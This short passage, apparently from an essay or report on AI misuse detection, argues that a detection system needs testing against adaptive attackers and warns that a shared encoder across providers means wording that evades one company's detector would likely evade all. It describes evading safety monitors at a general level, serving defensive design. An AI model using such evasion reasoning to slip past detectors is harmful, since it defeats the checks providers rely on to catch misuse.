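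Such a system would need testing against people who know how it works. Adaptive attackers have evaded stateful detectors built to protect image classifiers. Sharing one encoder among several providers would increase that risk, because wording that avoided a match at one company would probably avoid a match at the others.
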